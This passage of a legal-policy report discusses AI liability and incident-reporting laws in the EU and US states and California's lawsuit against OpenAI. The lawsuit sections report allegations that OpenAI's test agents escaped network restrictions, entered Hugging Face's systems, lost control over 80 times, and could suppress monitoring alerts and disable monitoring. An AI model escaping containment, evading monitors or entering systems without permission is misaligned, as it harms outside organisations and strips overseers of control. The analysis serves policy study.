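The revised EU Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It now explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It does not require any test or policy. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

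Suppose the hospital's assistant drops a drug allergy from a patient's record and the patient becomes seriously ill. The patient could claim compensation from the software firm as the manufacturer of the assistant. If a defect in the model caused the error, the developer could also be liable as the manufacturer of a component. The Directive counts raw materials as components, so under this law it no longer matters whether a model is more like a raw material or a component. Any one of the liable companies may have to pay the whole amount and then seek a share from the others. A contract can divide the loss between companies, but it can't take away the patient's claim. The hospital didn't make the product, so a claim against it would normally fall under national medical law.

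Red team reports could be important evidence in such cases. If a patient has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and a company that refuses risks having its product presumed defective. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but that would be hard to argue about a published jailbreak. It also can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was a missing safety update it could have supplied. These rules give companies a financial reason to fix known flaws even where no regulator has ordered them to.

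The Directive doesn't help with most of the flaws in the railway and hospital examples. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A privacy violation, discrimination or a purely financial loss isn't enough on its own for a claim. A passenger whose travel dates reached a stranger couldn't claim for that alone, though she might be able to if a stalker used them to find and injure her. The passenger who got worse refund advice would have to rely on other laws.

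### Reporting and audits in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a law about published policies. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models are trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. A company can face a penalty for not having outsiders test its models only if it published a promise to do so.

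Before releasing a new frontier model, large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. They must send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. This duty is valuable because many of the incidents of 2026 happened before release.

The definition of a *critical safety incident* is narrow. It covers losing control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, only if this causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

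The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and its known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI might still have had to report it under the deception category because the agents got around the company's network restrictions, but its lawyers could dispute both that this was deception and that it increased catastrophic risk. A company could therefore lose control of its agents dozens of times without clearly having to report any of the incidents.

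SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. An outside tester can therefore report an incident to someone other than the developer, but only if it meets the same narrow definition. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office publishes only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely copies California's law, with a shorter reporting deadline. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition would have made developers responsible for the level of risk itself, but later amendments removed it. As amended, the Act requires developers to publish a policy, comply with it and report incidents.

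Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks. Charnock and colleagues quote two of its provisions. One requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The other requires them to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements. An auditor who finds that a company did everything in its framework can approve the company even if the framework is weak. The auditor would still catch a company that promised tests and never ran them, which a reader of the published framework could not do.

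Two California bills from the 2025–26 session concern outside assessors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could have used the certificate in its defence when people sued over injuries or property damage, which would have given developers a reason to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. It would have made auditors easier to check, but would not have required any company to hire one.

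The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains similar commitments but has no legal force, so a signatory cannot be sued for breaking the accord itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that repeats these promises to customers and then breaks them may still be open to a lawsuit, since California's main claims against OpenAI include misleading the public about safety.

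### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims, so the state's account of OpenAI's conduct is still an allegation.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, ran them without proper oversight in an environment they could escape from, and broke its own internal policies.

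California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. It also objects to agents entering other organizations' systems without permission. The claim about misleading statements depends on OpenAI's promises. A developer that had said nothing about its testing would be harder to sue on this ground, which gives developers an incentive to disclose less.

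The second claim is *public nuisance*, which International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains as a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. This claim is difficult because the known victims are particular organizations. The state therefore argues that future losses of control could endanger practically anything that relies on a computer or the internet. A court would have to accept that future risk as a present nuisance. Californian courts have held paint makers liable for a public nuisance, but in that case the lead was already on the walls of people's homes.

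California wants court orders to change how OpenAI develops and tests models, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

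80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The state could get a much larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements or the people who relied on them. Even so, the court orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. A judge who set conditions for testing would impose a duty that neither SB 53 nor the accord contains.

The figure of 80 has changed meaning as people have repeated it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Attorney General Rob Bonta then called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint wrote of at least 80 reported cyber incidents. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Outsiders can't tell how many were attacks.

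The state blames OpenAI for that uncertainty. It served the company with a subpoena on 29 September, judging by the date of the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI has since responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

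OpenAI disputes this account. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a statement from its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. If other labs have the same problem, that is a good argument for rules covering all of them, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's statements were misleading.

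The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's published account, its staff followed up an internal alert, found Hugging Face credentials and called Hugging Face themselves. This dispute over who contacted whom may be fairly easy to settle with phone records and alert logs. Settling it wouldn't decide the case, because the state's larger complaint is about the warning signs before the attack.

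The Associated Press reports that Bonta's suit also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, citing the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is legally risky. A mandatory reporting law would reduce this problem because withholding the findings would also be legally risky.

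Other suits rely on different legal theories. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the same attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Florida's suit of June 2026 concerns ChatGPT and includes negligence and strict liability among its ten counts (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Strict liability would work much like the EU's Directive, because Florida wouldn't have to show that OpenAI was careless. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a user who later carried out a mass shooting (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). If that claim succeeded, a developer's duty to disclose could extend to its users' actions. OpenAI, the developer, is a defendant in all of these suits.

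### Duties that no text assigns

None of these laws requires a developer to tell its competitors about a flaw they share. Suppose a researcher reports a prompt injection to developer A that also works on B's and C's models. A must tell the AI Office or an American state only if the flaw leads to an incident that meets the legal definition. A can fix its own model and leave the other two exposed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share such information, but the agreement is voluntary.

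The closest legal duty is in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. From December 2027, makers of connected devices and software will have to report a vulnerability they find in a component to its supplier. A software firm covered by that law might then have to report a flaw in the model it uses to the model's developer. The duty goes up the supply chain, so it wouldn't require the developer to warn a rival.

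The reporting rules also have a gap for serious findings that haven't yet caused harm. The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, and a red team that finds a dangerous flaw in a contained test usually hasn't caused one. For example, OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May, six weeks before the attack that might have required a report. A company that monitors its agents poorly may also learn of an incident very late, which delays its deadline.

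These laws also don't require a developer to warn every outsider whose systems its agents have entered. Privacy law mostly puts the duty to report a breach on the organization that was breached. In the EU, that organization usually has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority of a personal data breach, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. An organization that hasn't noticed the intrusion can't do either, and a developer whose logs show the intrusion may have no duty to inform that organization.

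Outside testers have no general right to an answer when they report a flaw. Apart from the new ban on intimate images and child abuse material, none of the AI laws requires a company to respond to an outsider's report by a fixed date, repair the flaw or let anyone retest it. An Illinois auditor could check for unanswered reports only if the law's requirements or the company's own framework covered them. If the railway's tester wrote to the railway, the software firm and the developer, the AI laws would not require any of them to reply.
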